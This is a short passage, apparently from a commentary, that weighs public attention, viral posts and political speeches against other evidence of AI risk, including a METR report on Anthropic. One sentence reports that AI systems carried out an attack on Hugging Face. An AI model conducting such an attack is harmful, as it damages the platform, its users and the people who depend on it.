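People who accept this have to treat the return of attention in September 2026 the same way. If the drop in news coverage was mostly noise, so were the 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's posts and most of the political speeches that followed. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because AI systems carried it out. METR's report on Anthropic is also evidence, but mainly about how soon very capable systems might arrive.
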